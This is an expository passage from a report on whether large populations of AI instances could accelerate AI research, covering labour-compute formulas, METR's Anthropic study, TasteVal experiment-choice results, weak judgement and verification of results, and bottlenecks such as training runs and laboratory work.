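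Other forecasters use formulas with explicit exponents. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. A thousandfold increase in labour alone would then speed up progress about 45 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that labour and experiments matter about equally. This amounts to an exponent of 0.5 on labour, so the same increase would speed up progress about 32 times.

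Neither formula has a term for how similar the workers are. Both also treat a tenfold increase in speed as equivalent to ten times as many workers, provided the two supply the same amount of labour. Cotra warns against equating them when she describes a tenfold gain in labour. Ten people working together don't accomplish ten times as much per hour as one person, so she pictures a single researcher who does ten days of work each day. If a team's output grows with the square root of its size, matching that researcher would take a hundred people.

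### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a developer has to divide its computers between running AI copies and experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore split research effort into cognitive labour and research computing power, and asked how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A low σ means extra thinking helps little without extra experiments.

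Suppose labour and computing power count equally, and a company gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more computing power for experiments. Its effective research effort, before any parallelisation penalty, rises as follows:

| How well labour replaces experiments | Rise in effective effort |
|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 2 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 32 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 266 times |
| Perfectly | about 500 times |

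Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways from data on four AI companies and got conflicting results. Labour could replace experiments fairly easily in one estimate, but not in the other, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues write that, under that assumption, the limited data suggest better software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion, by which they mean years of progress in months or less. They add that nobody knows whether the assumption is true. Small experiments may reveal little about very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

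Computing power also seems to have mattered in the best-documented recent case of acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Outsiders can't check all of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR relied on most heavily in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

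Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. A model's capabilities depend on both software and training compute, so software has to improve about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments are equally important, this requires about four to nine times as much labour, the square of the software speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra calls hers very uncertain, and people's estimates of their own productivity are not a strong check on it.

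Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for experiments. Accounting for this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to below half. METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but training compute is different from computing power for experiments, so this doesn't settle whether Tadepalli is right. If Tadepalli is right, a good part of the extra instances' effect depended on the company buying more computing power for experiments.

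Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The case is good evidence that a large workforce of instances can already speed up research considerably. But we can't infer λ from it, because over the same year the instances became more capable as well as more numerous, and the company's computing power grew.

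To slow AI progress, Larsen and Dean (2026), two contributors to *AI 2027*, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for research to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company without the cap, this research takes 64 per cent of computing power, so even cutting its share by more than three-quarters would cause only a modest delay.

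In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had generally estimated. This makes it more plausible that a larger research workforce could speed up progress without larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and his figures don't separate the ideas of AI instances from those of people.

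### Choosing experiments

Instances can make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or aligning a model against hostile prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each run had one graphics processor for up to 40 hours of computing. At least two experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt.

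On average, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts to reach the same results, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Efficiency among leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, the successor to the forecast in *AI 2027*. The chance that better choice of experiments would be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

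The quality of the models' final solutions, ignoring how quickly they reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 solutions, and none contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. Neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this isn't evidence that people are more original, but the test measures skill at tuning and combining known methods more than at finding new ones.

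TasteVal also provides little evidence about the effect of more copies, because each run had one researcher working through its experiments in order. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that longer runs and larger clusters are not interchangeable, because a longer run gives a researcher more rounds in which to learn from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53 per cent more, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. A thousand copies discussing each experiment would probably gain more from their different ideas, if they had any, than from the extra thinking.

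### Work that nobody can check quickly

The strongest evidence of progress comes from tasks with a clear score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. With a longer horizon, each copy in a population can take on a larger piece of work without a person to guide it. But the paper's measurements are of single models and don't test how well many copies divide a project.

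Models did worse in METR's tests of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models compared pairs of AI safety research proposals, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers' own estimated agreement was 77 per cent. A vote among a thousand copies would probably not raise the model's agreement to that level.

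On four of their problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models only that a hidden score existed, without explaining how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. The experts had not faced this harder version, so the comparison is unfair to the models, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Still, the drop suggests that the trend on problems with a clear score overstates how far models have come on ordinary research, where working out what to measure is part of the work.

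Checking results also becomes more important as the number of instances grows. Suppose 1,000 instances propose equally good methods and each method gets one noisy score. The top score will exceed its method's true quality by about 3.2 standard deviations of the noise, purely by luck. With a million instances, the gap is about 4.9. Rerunning the leading methods corrects for this but leaves less computing power for new ideas. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the strongest human experts measured this noise in their first experiment and ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied.

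### Steps that take time

Adding instances can't speed up all of the work. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a developer needs a year to produce a new model, with three months of training and nine months of research that instances can speed up. If λ = 0.5 and the research goes 32 times as fast, the whole cycle takes about three months and one week. If λ = 0.75 and the research goes 178 times as fast, the cycle is only about a week shorter. At that point, the length of the training run matters far more than the value of λ.

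Developers may be able to shorten that step. They can keep improving a model after its main training, or train more efficiently to reach the same ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Neither would shorten delays outside the computer. Biologists may need slow, expensive laboratory experiments to know whether an idea works, and a vaccine that AI designs in an afternoon still has to be manufactured, distributed and given to people one at a time.
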